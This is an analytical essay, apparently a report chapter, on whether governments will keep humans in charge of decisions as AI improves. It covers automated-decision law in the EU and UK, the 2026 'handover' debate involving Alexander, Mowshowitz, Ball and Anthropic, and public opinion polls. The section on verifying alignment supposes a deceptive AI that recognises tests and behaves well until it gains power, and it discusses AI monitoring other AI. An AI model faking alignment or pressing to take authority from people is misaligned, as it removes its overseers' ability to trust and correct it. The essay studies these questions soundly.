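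Many members of Congress have also had little reason to resist when presidents make the decisions about war. A vote on a war can ruin a career if the war goes badly, whereas a member who never votes can praise a victory or criticise a defeat. Congress still controls military spending, and in 1973 it used that power to end the bombing of Cambodia. But in most conflicts it has let the president decide, and it seldom uses its formal authority.

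### What makes a norm last

These cases suggest four conditions that help a norm survive. It helps if the norm is entrenched, meaning legally harder to change than ordinary law, if courts are willing to enforce it, if powerful officials gain from it, and if people can easily see when someone has broken it. These conditions distinguish the norms that held from the one that did not, but a handful of cases cannot prove that they are the right conditions.

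| Norm | Entrenched? | Do courts enforce it? | Do officials gain from it? | Are breaches easy to see? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Federal Reserve sets interest rates | Partly | Yes, by one vote | Yes | Usually |
| Parliament can remove the government (Italy, Greece) | Yes | Rarely needed | Yes | Yes |
| Congress decides on war | Yes | Rarely | Often not | Yes, but presidents dispute them |
| Humans have the legal right to decide | Partly | Often | Yes | Yes |
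| Humans decide in practice | Hardly | Rarely | Often not | No |

Making a constitutional rule hard to amend does not ensure that it will hold. The US Constitution's clause on declaring war is among the hardest rules in the world to change, but neither judges nor most legislators defended it. Rigid rules can even do harm. In *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton estimate that a typical constitution lasts only about 19 years and find that flexible ones tend to last longer, because politicians who cannot amend a rule may replace it or ignore it.

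Whether a breach is visible matters because people have to act together to punish a ruler. Barry Weingast argued in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of Law* (1997) that citizens can do this only if they agree on what counts as a violation. Anyone can recognise the dismissal of a central bank governor, but lawyers could argue for months over whether bombing Libya counted as hostilities.

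The norm that humans author government decisions is only partly entrenched, at best. Constitutions reserve the highest offices for people; the US Constitution, for example, requires the president to be at least 35. But hardly any constitution forbids an office-holder from signing whatever a machine drafts. Most decisions about benefits, visas or taxes are governed by ordinary statutes, so a legislature could reassign them to a machine by a simple majority.

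Courts can enforce the norm when an official has plainly not decided anything, though this does not always help the citizen. In the 2018 Australian case *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a man had received a computer-generated letter that appeared to cancel most of the interest on his tax debt. Two of the three judges held that the letter was not a decision because nobody had gone through the mental process of making one, so he still owed the money. The dissenting judge thought the law should adapt to automated decisions. The case would have been harder if an official had glanced at the letter and clicked "approve", and judges are generally reluctant to examine how carefully an official thought.

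Officials also have more reason to keep the legal power to decide than to review each case themselves. A minister gains status from being the person who signs, and a ruler who gave that up would lose power over rivals. Studying the file mostly brings the minister extra work and more responsibility for the result. Outsiders would also be much quicker to notice a bill that let software order detentions than to notice that officials had stopped reading the files.

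By these four conditions, humans' legal right to decide looks about as secure as the Federal Reserve's independence, or somewhat more so. Their actual control over decisions looks weaker than Congress's war power, because its loss is harder to notice than the start of a war.

### Laws that already require a person

A few laws do address automated decisions directly, and they are older than modern AI. In 1978 France prohibited courts from basing a judgment about someone's conduct on an automated profile of their personality. Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them.

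In December 2023 the EU's highest court broadly interpreted Article 22 of the GDPR, which restricts fully automated decisions. A German credit agency had argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This is one of the few legal rules that depends on what effectively determines a decision rather than on who has the formal authority to make it.

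But Article 22 makes exceptions for automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that the person has explicitly agreed to, or that a law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception lets a government automate its own decisions by passing a law. Since 2017 Germany has allowed machines to issue official decisions if a law permits it and the decision involves no discretion. Britain had already gone further in 1998 by letting a computer make social security decisions as long as an officer was responsible for operating it.

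Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, which include many used in policing, migration and welfare, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The person overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard its output and stop it. These requirements don't oblige that person to make the decision. For some uses of remote biometric identification, such as matching a face against a database, at least two people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it.

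Companies that breach the EU AI Act's rules on human oversight can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover. McClune (2026), in *Under the EU AI Act, the human in the loop*, therefore goes too far in complaining that nobody says how companies should provide this oversight or how anyone will enforce it. The complaint is closer to the truth for governments, since each member state may decide whether to fine its own public authorities at all.

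### How Britain and the EU loosened the rules

Britain kept the GDPR's rules when it left the European Union, but the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* rewrote Article 22 to let organisations make most significant decisions by machine alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention if they ask. The old restriction on automated decisions now applies mainly to those that use sensitive data, such as health or ethnicity, and a law can authorise automation in some of these cases too.

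This means a person gets involved after the decision instead of before it. Someone who loses a benefit under the new rules may have to ask for a human review while already without the money. The Act does not require any department to automate decisions, so the norm has not failed in British government. But data protection law no longer prevents departments from automating many of them.

Under the Act, a decision counts as automated if it had no "meaningful human involvement", and ministers may specify by regulation which cases have it. This requires a vote in both Houses of Parliament but not a new Act. The test is weaker for the intelligence services, where the rules on automation don't apply if a human had an opportunity to accept, reject or influence the decision, even if no one used it.

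The EU has postponed its rules on human oversight rather than repealing them. Its amendment to the AI Act, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most duties for high-risk systems were due to start. *Digital Omnibus on AI* calculates a delay of 16 months for uses such as policing and employment, where the duties now begin on 2 December 2027, and of 12 months for AI built into regulated products, where they begin on 2 August 2028. The amendment withdrew nothing that already applied and added two prohibitions.

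Competitiveness was one reason for the European delay. The regulation's official title, quoted in Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), includes the word "simplification". The law firm NetLaw describes the aims as simpler compliance, lighter administrative burdens and a stronger European position in the AI market. Another reason was that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late.

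The British case is similar. RPC's *The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 commencement update* calls the changes "pro-business". When the government introduced the bill in October 2024, it promised better public services and a £10 billion boost to the economy, though that estimate covered the whole bill, not just automated decisions.

In both cases, the pressure came from the cost of the rules to businesses and from hopes for economic growth. The main argument was not that machines decide better than officials, or that a rival government was gaining an advantage by dropping its veto. This pressure weakened one requirement for a human decision within eight years and delayed another before it took effect.

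Competition also limited how far Britain went. Without the EU's formal finding that British law protects personal data adequately, British companies cannot easily receive data from Europe. According to a legal briefing published by Mondaq, concern about losing this status stopped the government from making the larger changes it had wanted. That restraint depends on the EU keeping its own rules strict. White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains that the AI amendment was one part of a package the European Commission proposed in November 2025. Another part would relax Article 22 by letting companies automate a decision that a contract requires even if a person could have made it.

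## Is there a good reason to keep humans in charge if AI decides better?

Britain and the EU relaxed their rules on automated decisions without anyone arguing that machines should rule. Governments will find it even easier to relax such rules if the people who defend the rules start to doubt the reasons for them. Since October 2026, people who build AI or write about it have publicly debated whether humans should stay in charge once AI makes better decisions.

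### The state as a service provider

The best-known case for letting AI take charge is *Against Against Handover* (2026) by Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten. Alexander treats the state as a provider of services, which people may automate as they automate other services. Parekh (2026) explains in *AI* that Alexander separates this view from successionism, the belief that AI should replace humans as rulers of the Earth even at humans' expense. A "handoverist" still puts human interests first but thinks an aligned AI, one whose goals match those interests, might serve them best by being in control.

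Mills reports that some people in the industry make a similar argument about cars. They say that once statistics show autonomous vehicles to be safer, people should drive much less, if at all. On this view, it is irrational or even unethical to refuse to hand over control if AI can prevent disasters better than any person.

The comparison works for much of what governments do. Few people care who calculates a parking fine if the amount is right. But a passenger in a self-driving car still chooses the destination, and governments also have to choose their goals. A water company can build a reservoir, but someone has to decide whether a town's water supply is worth flooding a village.

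How much of this would be left to AI depends on the form of AI rule. Parekh lists Alexander's five forms: Kemalist AI, President Claude, Parliament of Angels, Night Watchman and God. Turkey's army long saw itself as the guardian of the principles of Kemal Atatürk, the republic's founder, and removed several elected governments. A Kemalist AI would presumably leave ordinary politics to people and step in when they broke certain basic rules. President Claude would put an AI like Anthropic's model into an existing office, and a Parliament of Angels would divide power among several AIs. A night-watchman state protects people from violence, theft and fraud and does little else.

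In the fifth form, once people were satisfied that a godlike AI was fully aligned, they would ask it to "please arrange the world as you see fit" (quoted in Teslo, 2026, *Handing over humanity*). Teslo, a scientist and writer, understands Alexander to favour this form.

An AI can make many decisions and still be removable. If an AI president served a four-year term and a legislature could impeach it, people could take the office back. An AI that only provided security might interfere with daily life far less, but if it controlled all the weapons, nobody could dismiss it. The second arrangement is closer to a handover of power, even though the AI would make fewer decisions.

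Teslo objects mainly on grounds of consent, arguing that it is hard to see when most of humanity would have agreed to a handover, or what democracy would mean after one. People could not leave an AI that governed everywhere the way they can leave a bad phone company. Alexander's supporters could fairly reply that nobody consents to being born in France either. But elections partly make up for this, because people who never agreed to a government can still help remove it.

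Voters could also approve a handover in a referendum, which would answer part of Teslo's objection. But if the handover were permanent, they would be giving up the choice for everyone born later. Ordinary referendums leave later voters free to choose differently. Britain voted in 1975 to stay in the European Economic Community, and in 2016 it voted to leave its successor, the European Union.

### How sure would anyone have to be?

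Alexander's fifth form depends on people being able to tell that the AI is aligned. Let q be the probability that it is. Let G be what people gain by giving final authority to an aligned AI, and L what they lose if it turns out not to be aligned. If they cannot undo the handover, it is worth making only if qG is greater than (1 − q)L, or

q > L/(G + L).

If the loss would be 99 times as large as the gain, people need to be more than 99% sure.

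G is smaller than it first appears, because it includes only the benefits people could not get while keeping a veto. A government can use AI to forecast floods or design drugs without letting it rule. Where officials wrongly override good advice, as the clinicians did in several studies, G includes avoiding the harm they cause. L could be very large, since it may include the interests of everyone who lives after the handover.

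Testing may not make people confident enough that an AI is aligned. Suppose they are 90% sure at first, and they have a test that an aligned AI always passes and a deceptive one passes half the time. After one pass they should be about 95% sure, and after four independent passes a little over 99%. But if a deceptive AI can recognise every test and behave well until it has power, it will always pass, and they should remain 90% sure however many tests they run. An AI able to govern the world might also be very good at persuading people that it deserved to. Teslo doubts that anyone could ever establish that such an AI was benevolent.

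Democracies also appoint presidents without proof that they are benevolent, and manage the risk by making the appointment temporary. If people had a 90% chance of noticing a misaligned AI and removing it before it did serious harm, the expected loss would fall to a tenth, and they would need to be about 91% confident that the AI was aligned, rather than 99%. A reversible experiment is therefore much easier to justify than a permanent handover. This reasoning supports a President Claude that people can remove more than a God, and an AI adviser more than either.

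### What democracy is for

If the alignment problem were solved, people who oppose AI rule would need a reason other than the risk of disaster. In *The Perfect Politician*, Lechterman (2024) argues that proposals for AI in politics rest on different assumptions about why democracy is valuable. Political philosophers have not settled that question, so they have no agreed reason to reject an artificial politician that reliably got better results.

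Instrumental defences justify democracy by its results. In 1785 the Marquis de Condorcet proved that a large group of voters can be far more reliable than any of its members. If 1,001 people answer a yes-or-no question independently and each has a 51% chance of being right, the majority will be right about 74% of the time. With 10,001 people, it will be right about 98% of the time. Real voters read the same news and make the same mistakes, so electorates are less reliable than this. An AI that was more reliable than the electorate would defeat this argument, although voters could become more accurate by asking it for advice.

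A stronger instrumental defence is that voters can dismiss a government without proving exactly what it did wrong or agreeing on what should replace it. This power is useful whenever a ruler might turn out to be bad, even if everyone was confident beforehand. It loses its value only if people can be certain that the ruler will be good, which again raises the problem of verification.

In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill imagined something close to an AI ruler, a good despot of "superhuman mental activity" who manages all of a nation's affairs. He objected that the people would become passive, since nothing they thought about public life would make any difference. An AI could try to prevent this by leaving some decisions to them. But if it corrected every serious mistake, people would soon learn that their decisions were only exercises.

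Intrinsic defences hold that self-government matters apart from its results. In *Democratic Authority*, Estlund (2008) asks the expert who claims a right to rule, "You might be correct, but what makes you boss?" On Estlund's account, rulers need a justification acceptable to all reasonable points of view, and people can reasonably disagree about who the experts are. This defence weakens when AI is visibly better and results are easy to measure. After enough accurate flood forecasts, it is no longer reasonable to deny that the system forecasts well, though people can still reasonably disagree about other questions, such as how much risk to accept for frail patients.

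Another intrinsic defence is that democracy keeps some people from standing above others, as *Rule Over None II* (Kolodny 2014) argues. This argument is weaker against rule by an AI than against rule by a king, because an AI that ruled everyone would not by itself raise any person above another. The argument becomes strong again if a company or a president sets the AI's goals, since they would then rule everyone else through it. An AI that nobody controls would therefore best meet the standard of equality, but nobody could reverse its rule.

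Republican philosophers, who define freedom as not being at another's mercy, would object to an AI with final authority even if it treated people well. Pettit (1997) argues in *Republicanism* that a slave with a gentle master is still unfree, because the master could interfere at any time. Manuel Quezon, who led the Philippines towards independence from the United States, is remembered for preferring a government run like hell by Filipinos to one run like heaven by Americans. His reason was that Filipinos could always change a bad government of their own, so even his defence of self-rule depended partly on being able to reverse a mistake.

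Intrinsic defences must also account for how little each person's vote matters. Someone who usually votes for the losing side in an electorate of 40 million does not control the government in any ordinary sense. In *Against Democracy*, Brennan (2016) argues that people have a right to competent government, which ignorant voters violate when they impose bad decisions on everyone else. Equality answers Brennan better than personal control does, because a vote can give people equal standing even if it almost never changes a result.

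It is also unclear how much harm self-government justifies. If human control of flood warnings caused a thousand extra deaths a year, few people would think it justified them. But voters could choose an automated warning system themselves and keep the power to replace it. Most of the intrinsic arguments would allow this, because they concern who sets the government's aims and who can dismiss it. They give less support to a rule that an official must examine every order. Justifying that rule requires either the narrower argument that Engin and colleagues make about accountability or evidence that the official catches errors.

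### If superintelligence makes human control unstable

Dean Ball, who heads strategic futures at OpenAI and formerly advised the White House on AI, disputes the idea that humans are bound to hand over control to AI. Ball adapted the essay *The Silent Consensus* (2026) from a lecture given at Harvard in October, and notes in it that the views are Ball's own. The Harvard Crimson covered the lecture in *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026). Ball said the industry largely accepts that AI will take growing control of companies and governments because people think this is inevitable, not because they all think it is good.

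Ball rejects both the outcome and the fatalism. Ball argued that someone who believed in the silent consensus five or ten years ago would have expected today's AI to cause far more unemployment than it has. This is good evidence that people in the industry misjudge how fast society changes, but weaker evidence about who decides, because people can keep their jobs while losing effective authority. For example, Poland's job-centre clerks were all still employed while they were changing fewer than one in a hundred of the algorithm's results.

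Ball also conceded that if autonomous AI companies began to beat human competitors, "many foundational tenets of liberalism may well have to go out the window". Ball's optimism therefore depends on the outcome of the competition that Kulveit and colleagues describe, and a person who shares all of Ball's values could still expect a handover.

Mowshowitz (2026), who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, challenges opponents of handover in *Being Against Handoverism*. Mowshowitz dislikes handover too, but argues that except for not building superintelligence, every alternative Mowshowitz knows of would be worse or would fall apart. Mowshowitz therefore thinks AI companies that reject handover have no real plan and are hoping somebody will work one out later, perhaps with the AI's help.

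In the most developed alternative Mowshowitz discusses, Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at OpenAI, proposes that people use AI systems to monitor other AI systems. Aligned systems would stay ahead of misaligned ones and keep them too weak to endanger the world, while people kept control of the aligned ones. According to Mowshowitz, Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. The proposal needs a limit on how fast AI improves, but Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one.

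A small risk each year is enough to make human control unstable in the long run. If people had a 2% chance of losing control each year, they would be more likely than not to lose it within 35 years. Supporters of handing control to AI could argue that they are only choosing the time and terms of something that would happen anyway, and that a planned transfer to a tested AI is better than an accidental one to an untested AI.

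That reply works only if people can verify the AI before the transfer. If they cannot, a handover takes the whole risk at once, while continued human control spreads it over decades in which people might learn how to reduce it. Even 35 years of human control could be well worth having if it gives people time to find a better arrangement. Mowshowitz has a stronger argument when he demands that opponents of handover say whether they would accept a limit on building superintelligence. Without one, their own industry may soon make the human control they defend impossible.

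All of this applies less strongly to AI that falls short of superintelligence. A ministry that uses a language model to rank disability appeals can hire more officials or cancel the contract, so Mowshowitz's objection is no reason to stop having its officials review appeals now.

### The dispute over Anthropic

The argument reached a wider audience on 25 November 2026, when the news site Axios published Mills's first article about Anthropic. People familiar with the company's internal discussions told Mills that some employees had come to agree that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. The article called this a common view inside the company. It also mentioned an old product slide, revealed in litigation, that described Anthropic's vision as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

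The report relies on unnamed sources and concerns some employees, so it does not show that handover is Anthropic's policy. A spokesperson replied that Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, had often publicly argued for human control, and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies had already criticised the idea without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI said earlier in November that people should have agency over the future.

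Amodei answered the same day in a post that Castro quotes. He called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI, and wrote that AI should remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes". Amodei's denial rests on a distinction that Mills (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*. Amodei opposes handing government to AI, but thinks it clearly desirable in many cases to let AI drive a car, design a cancer drug or write software from start to finish. He also accused rival executives of repeating slogans about human control without doing anything different in their products. Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft's AI chief, agreed with Amodei, according to Constantin (2026) in *Amodei says he does not want to ‘surrender human free will’*.

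People who know Amodei's record disagree about whether to believe the denial. Mowshowitz finds it consistent with Amodei's earlier public statements and thinks Axios framed the matter uncharitably. Williams (2026) argues in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him* that it is reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and that other Anthropic leaders have been much more explicit. One of them may be co-founder Tom Brown, whom Parekh lists as expecting a "handoff", based on a 2025 interview.

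Amodei's earlier remarks are consistent with both readings. Mills reports that in February he said democracies might one day need autonomous weapons, and also told the *New York Times* that society should want AI to take over decisions where lives and safety are at stake. But he has also said that there will be many cases where people should stay in charge even if they decide worse. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) points out that the November post did not address the earlier remarks.

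Amodei's distinction between governing and completing tasks is hard to apply to a state. Imposing a quarantine or taking a child away from violent parents is both a task and an act of government, as the flood evacuation is. A ministry could automate such tasks one at a time without ever handing over "governance", and still leave the minister little to decide. To make the distinction useful, Amodei would need to say which tasks a person must still be able to stop, and at what point.

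Wang and Altman face the same difficulty. Both reject a handover of society to AI, but a minister who signs every AI-drafted order unread could reject it too. A person can oppose a handover and still hold almost any view of the first three of the five arrangements for the flood, in which AI supplies the facts, ranks the options or sets the default.

### What executives' opinions predict

Expert opinion has persuaded governments to give up some power before, as when they made central banks independent. But politicians kept a good deal of power over those banks, and they would keep much less if they handed all final decisions to AI. No head of a major AI company now publicly defends a full handover, so a president who proposed one would have few powerful allies in the industry.

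Private opinion may be more favourable to handoverism. Parekh reports Teslo's estimate that 30 to 40% of the AI safety community outside the companies holds some version of it, and that the share is higher among people in core roles at the companies. Teslo was reporting conversations after three weeks in San Francisco, so the figure is an attentive newcomer's guess, and even if it is right, these people cannot change a constitution.

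But they can influence what governments buy. A company decides whether its system shows an official the documents it left out, whether it gives its recommendation before or after she records her own view, and whether rejecting a draft takes more work than approving it. Two companies whose leaders make identical speeches about human agency could sell products that differ in all these ways. Given Amodei's complaint about slogans, it seems fair to compare Anthropic with its rivals by what their products do when an official disagrees.

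People's opinions about handing decisions over to AI predict even less about gradual delegation. A department with a backlog can make an AI draft the default without first working out whether AI authority is legitimate, and its managers may sincerely believe in human control when they do it.

The executives also had an interest in saying this. Anthropic had sold shares to the public the week before Amodei's post, and Mills reports that some AI leaders privately fear that talk of handing decisions to AI is feeding a backlash against it. Their statements are therefore better evidence of what they think the public will accept than of what their companies will build.

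## Would the public refuse to be governed by AI decisions?

Most voters appear to agree with the AI executives who oppose handing government decisions to AI. In American polls from 2026, large majorities wanted people to stay in control of AI. Yet in 2021 half of Europeans said they would give some seats in parliament to an algorithm, and in 2025 two in five young American voters said they would let AI make most public policy. Opinion may have turned against the idea since then, but much of the difference comes from what the pollsters asked.

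### How half of Europe came to favour AI parliamentarians

The best-known figure comes from *European Tech Insights 2021* (2021), a report by the Center for the Governance of Change at IE University in Madrid. It found that 51% of Europeans favoured cutting the number of national parliamentarians and giving those seats to an algorithm "that would have access to your data to maximise your interests". The researchers surveyed 2,769 people in nine European countries, the United States and China, according to Sharecast News' *Over 50% of Europeans want to replace lawmakers with AI* (2021). Within Europe, support ranged from 31% in Britain to 66% in Spain. It was 40% in the United States and 75% in China.

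The survey question described an attractive proposal because it included a cut in the number of politicians, which many voters want regardless of AI. In September 2020, about 70% of Italian voters approved a plan to cut their parliament by a third. The question also assumed that the AI would serve the respondent's interests, which is the hardest thing to establish about a real system.

The same people were much less willing to let AI decide their own cases. After being told that AI can often be more accurate than humans, 70% of Europeans preferred a human to approve their welfare payments, and about two-thirds preferred one to decide on a work visa. It would be odd to trust an algorithm to write the welfare rules but not to apply them, so the 51% probably reflects feelings about parliament more than a considered wish for AI lawmakers. Two years earlier, IE University found that only one in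 four people in eight European countries would prefer AI to make important decisions about running their country.

Rasmussen Reports (2025) also began its American poll with politicians' failings, telling respondents that many Americans are unhappy with the effectiveness of officials and politicians. It then asked whether, if AI continues to improve, they would take power from most human lawmakers and let an advanced AI system control most public policy. Forty-one per cent supported the idea and 49% opposed it, with 34% of all respondents strongly opposed. The Heartland Institute (2025), the free-market think tank that ran the poll with Rasmussen, gives the sample as 1,496 likely voters aged 18 to 39, surveyed by 2 November 2025. Older voters might well have been less keen, since most people over 55 in the European survey opposed AI parliamentarians.

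A third survey shows that people can think AI is competent without wanting to be ruled by it. The Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that studies how the public can help govern AI, questioned 1,103 people in 69 countries. Of these, 36.6% thought AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, but only 3.7% chose an AI that decides for them when asked how they would most like community decisions handled. So at least about nine in ten of those who thought AI could do better than their representatives did not choose to let it decide. The exact ratio means little, because the two questions concerned different levels of government and the participants were mostly under 35 and comfortable online. But people like these are probably more open to AI than the average voter, which makes the 3.7% more striking.

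### Distrust of politicians is not trust in AI

Suppose a voter rates politicians 5 out of 10 and AI 4, so she picks politicians over AI. After a corruption scandal, she lowers her rating of politicians to 3 and picks AI, although her rating of AI is still 4. A pollster who only asks people to choose between the two will record a rise in support for AI government.

People who ran the polls interpret them similarly. Oscar Jonsson of IE University linked the European result to a decades-long decline in belief in democracy. Heartland's Donald Kendal told The Washington Times (2025) that young voters believe the current system is failing them economically and politically. Meanwhile, a March poll by Quinnipiac University (2026) found that 76% of Americans trusted information from AI only some of the time or hardly ever.

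People in CIP's survey were also unenthusiastic about human rulers, with only 8.4% wanting another person to make community decisions for them. Nearly half said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say was that their view would change nothing. The most popular choice, at 49.7%, was an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. These people seem to want more power for themselves, which they would not get from replacing their representative with a machine.

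Distrust of government can also reduce support for AI when the government uses it. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of research on public attitudes, includes a Thai study in which trust in government AI depended on trust in the government. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), a survey experiment with 1,198 people, respondents rated their trust in government at only 3 on a scale from 1 to 7. Even so, 49% wanted the government to use less AI and only 19% wanted more. People who dislike politicians may like the idea of replacing them with AI, but in practice the AI would usually be run by a ministry they have no reason to trust.

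### What Americans wanted in 2026

Polls from 2026 show more clearly that Americans want AI under human control, though "control" can mean many things. In a poll published in October, about 8 in 10 American adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Someone who would let AI act unless an official vetoes it could agree with that, as could someone who wants AI kept out of government entirely.

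The most useful poll for this question separated AI that assists from AI that decides. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* surveyed 5,154 adults in July and August 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place, parole or earlier medical treatment. More would let it assist, including 34% for hiring and 26% for parole. Between 45% and 54% did not want AI used in these decisions at all. The survey used an online panel with quotas instead of a random sample, so differences of a few points are unreliable, but the gap between support for AI assisting and AI deciding is much larger than that.

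Handing decisions over to AI is unpopular even in hopeful scenarios. In November the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 American adults about futures that AI companies describe as success. Teslo (2026) reports in *Building an unpopular world* that 68% wanted humans to make all major decisions and 59% rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI. Teslo opposes handover. The technology think tank ITIF had criticised an earlier Blue Rose survey in *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), saying the firm led with the 69% who thought superintelligent AI would be mostly harmful and buried a nearly even split between optimists and pessimists about AI's future. That is a fair warning about headlines, but it does not explain away the November result, because Rutgers asked less futuristic questions and found similar opposition to AI having the final say.

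Support for regulation is about as broad. In June the AI Policy Institute, which campaigns for AI safety rules, found that voters preferred mandatory standards to no regulation by 78% to 14%, according to *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported in September that 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. But a company could meet strict standards for its model and still sell it to a government department whose officials approve every draft it writes without reading it.

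Public opinion has not always constrained policy, even when a large majority agrees. On 25 February, three days before the war with Iran began, Morning Consult's *Flash Survey* (2026) found that 79% of Americans said a human should always make the final decision before any use of lethal force. The figure was 81% among both Democrats and Republicans. The Pentagon's directive did not guarantee that a human would make that decision.

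### Would people change their minds if AI did better?

Most of these polls measure opinions of AI as people imagine it now. Opposition should fade as AI visibly improves if people object because they think AI decides badly, but improvement should matter less if they object because they think humans should decide.

CIP asked respondents to assume that AI decides more accurately than humans. Even then, 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence and 65.8% said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. At least 45% of every demographic group agreed with the explanation that the decision belongs to people because they are the ones affected. This is close to the intrinsic defences of democracy, and accuracy plays no part in it. But respondents lose nothing by saying "never" in a survey, and their answers might change if a neighbouring country's AI judges halved reoffending.

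People use performance figures when they see them. In *Public attitudes on performance for algorithmic and human decision-makers* (Bansak and Paulson, 2024), about 9,000 people chose between pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, for releasing defendants before trial or approving loans. Each decision-maker's record included how many released defendants committed crimes or how many borrowers defaulted. It also included how often white and minority defendants were wrongly detained, or white and minority applicants wrongly turned down. The crime or default rate influenced choices most, and equal treatment of the two groups influenced them least. An algorithm that released fewer future offenders could therefore win a good deal of support, but governments rarely publish such records side by side.

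*Artificial fairness?*, a study of policing, found that people who had read about an apparently successful use of an algorithm were more likely to support police use of the technology, although scepticism remained. Personal experience may matter less. King's College London describes an experiment in which Yotam Margalit and Shir Raviv gave more than 1,500 workers either a human or an algorithmic manager. Working for the algorithm affected job satisfaction and performance but not views on AI in public policy, whereas factual information about the technology did change those views. If this holds more widely, acceptance of AI in government will depend more on what newspapers and politicians say about it than on how many people use a chatbot at work.

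Better performance can also make people uneasy. In *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, each participant judged tax, welfare and bail cases handled either by humans or by AI. Participants who read only about AI's efficiency trusted the government more but felt that citizens had less control. When the description also mentioned a risk, such as officials becoming dependent on the system, both trust and the sense of control fell. A government that advertises its AI's success may therefore gain approval at first but lose it when an opponent asks whether anyone could still switch the system off.

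Public acceptance of AI decisions fell in Switzerland as AI's abilities became obvious. *Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (2025) compares two surveys of about 1,500 people each, one from before ChatGPT appeared and one from after. The share who found it "not acceptable at all" for AI to make various decisions rose from 23% to 30%, and the share who wanted humans alone to decide rose from 18% to 26%. Other events between the surveys may have affected the results, and a chatbot's ability to write good essays doesn't show that it can make good decisions about bail. But the trend is hard to reconcile with the prediction that better AI will automatically win people over.

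In most experiments that compare humans, AI and combinations of the two, people object to AI alone. In *Artificial Intelligence for EU Decision-Making* (2020), participants rated decisions by AI alone as the least legitimate on every measure. They considered the existing human process the most democratic, but rated a mix of human and AI decision-making just as highly for the quality of its process and results. The evidence on single decisions is more varied. A review, *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* (2021), cites a survey in which 54% thought AI would make a fairer decision and 33% thought a human would. It also cites studies in which human oversight made algorithmic decisions seem fairer, though in one of them purely human decisions scored higher.

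The public may accept AI decisions even if humans play only a small part in them. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey paid people to forecast students' test results and let them choose whether to use a statistical model. Fewer than half chose the model when they had to accept its forecasts unchanged. About 70% chose it when they could adjust each forecast, and the share was similar whether the limit was ten percentile points or two. These people were adjusting their own forecasts, so the result may not transfer to citizens judging an official. If it does, most voters could be satisfied with a minister signing off on AI decisions, even when the minister changes almost nothing. Public resistance would then help keep officials formally in charge, but do much less to preserve their actual influence over decisions.

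AI can also make human decisions easier to accept. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay (2026) used an AI interviewer to collect people's experiences of policy issues and displayed them alongside predicted support for each policy. All 181 participants in an experiment saw decisions go against their wishes, but those who explored the display considered the decisions more legitimate. The sample was small, but this use of AI gives voters something they say they want without taking any decision from them.

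### Why the exam protest worked

The 2020 reversal of England's exam grades is the clearest case of a public forcing a government to abandon an algorithm. Ofqual's model gave each school a set of grades based mainly on its past results, then assigned them to pupils in the order their teachers had ranked them. A brilliant pupil at a school with poor past results could therefore lose a top grade because of how earlier pupils had done. For very small classes the model used teachers' grades instead, which helped private schools most. Their share of top grades rose by 4.7 percentage points, more than twice the increase at comprehensives.

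The model lowered about 280,000 grades, and the pupils all found out on the same morning. They could compare results with classmates, and many had just lost university places. Their parents voted in every constituency. The families knew whom to blame, because one regulator had built the model and one education secretary had asked the regulator to keep grades in line with earlier years. The government could switch to the teachers' grades without collecting new information. Scotland had already done so on 11 August, two days before England's results came out, and results for younger pupils, based on a similar model, were due on 20 August.

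The protesters did not need to show that the teachers' grades were more accurate. Adopting those generous grades raised the share of top grades by more than ten percentage points over the previous year. Voters accepted that inflation to get rid of decisions that looked unjust in individual cases. A government whose AI makes better decisions on average could face the same problem, because people who lose out judge it by their own case.

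The public got the decision reversed, but elected politicians took little of the blame they deserved. The head of Ofqual resigned and the education department's top civil servant lost his post, while Gavin Williamson, the education secretary, stayed for another year. Prime Minister Boris Johnson told pupils that a "mutant algorithm" had nearly derailed their grades, which ignored the fact that people had chosen its aims.

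Many AI-advised decisions would not produce a protest like this. Many Australians also received Robodebt notices, but the letters arrived at different times, and recipients often assumed they had made a mistake themselves. The automated scheme ran for more than three years. People refused a visa usually cannot vote in the country that refused them. When AI shapes a budget, nobody can point to the hospital that a different draft would have funded, and the finance minister who signed it can deny that the software made any difference.

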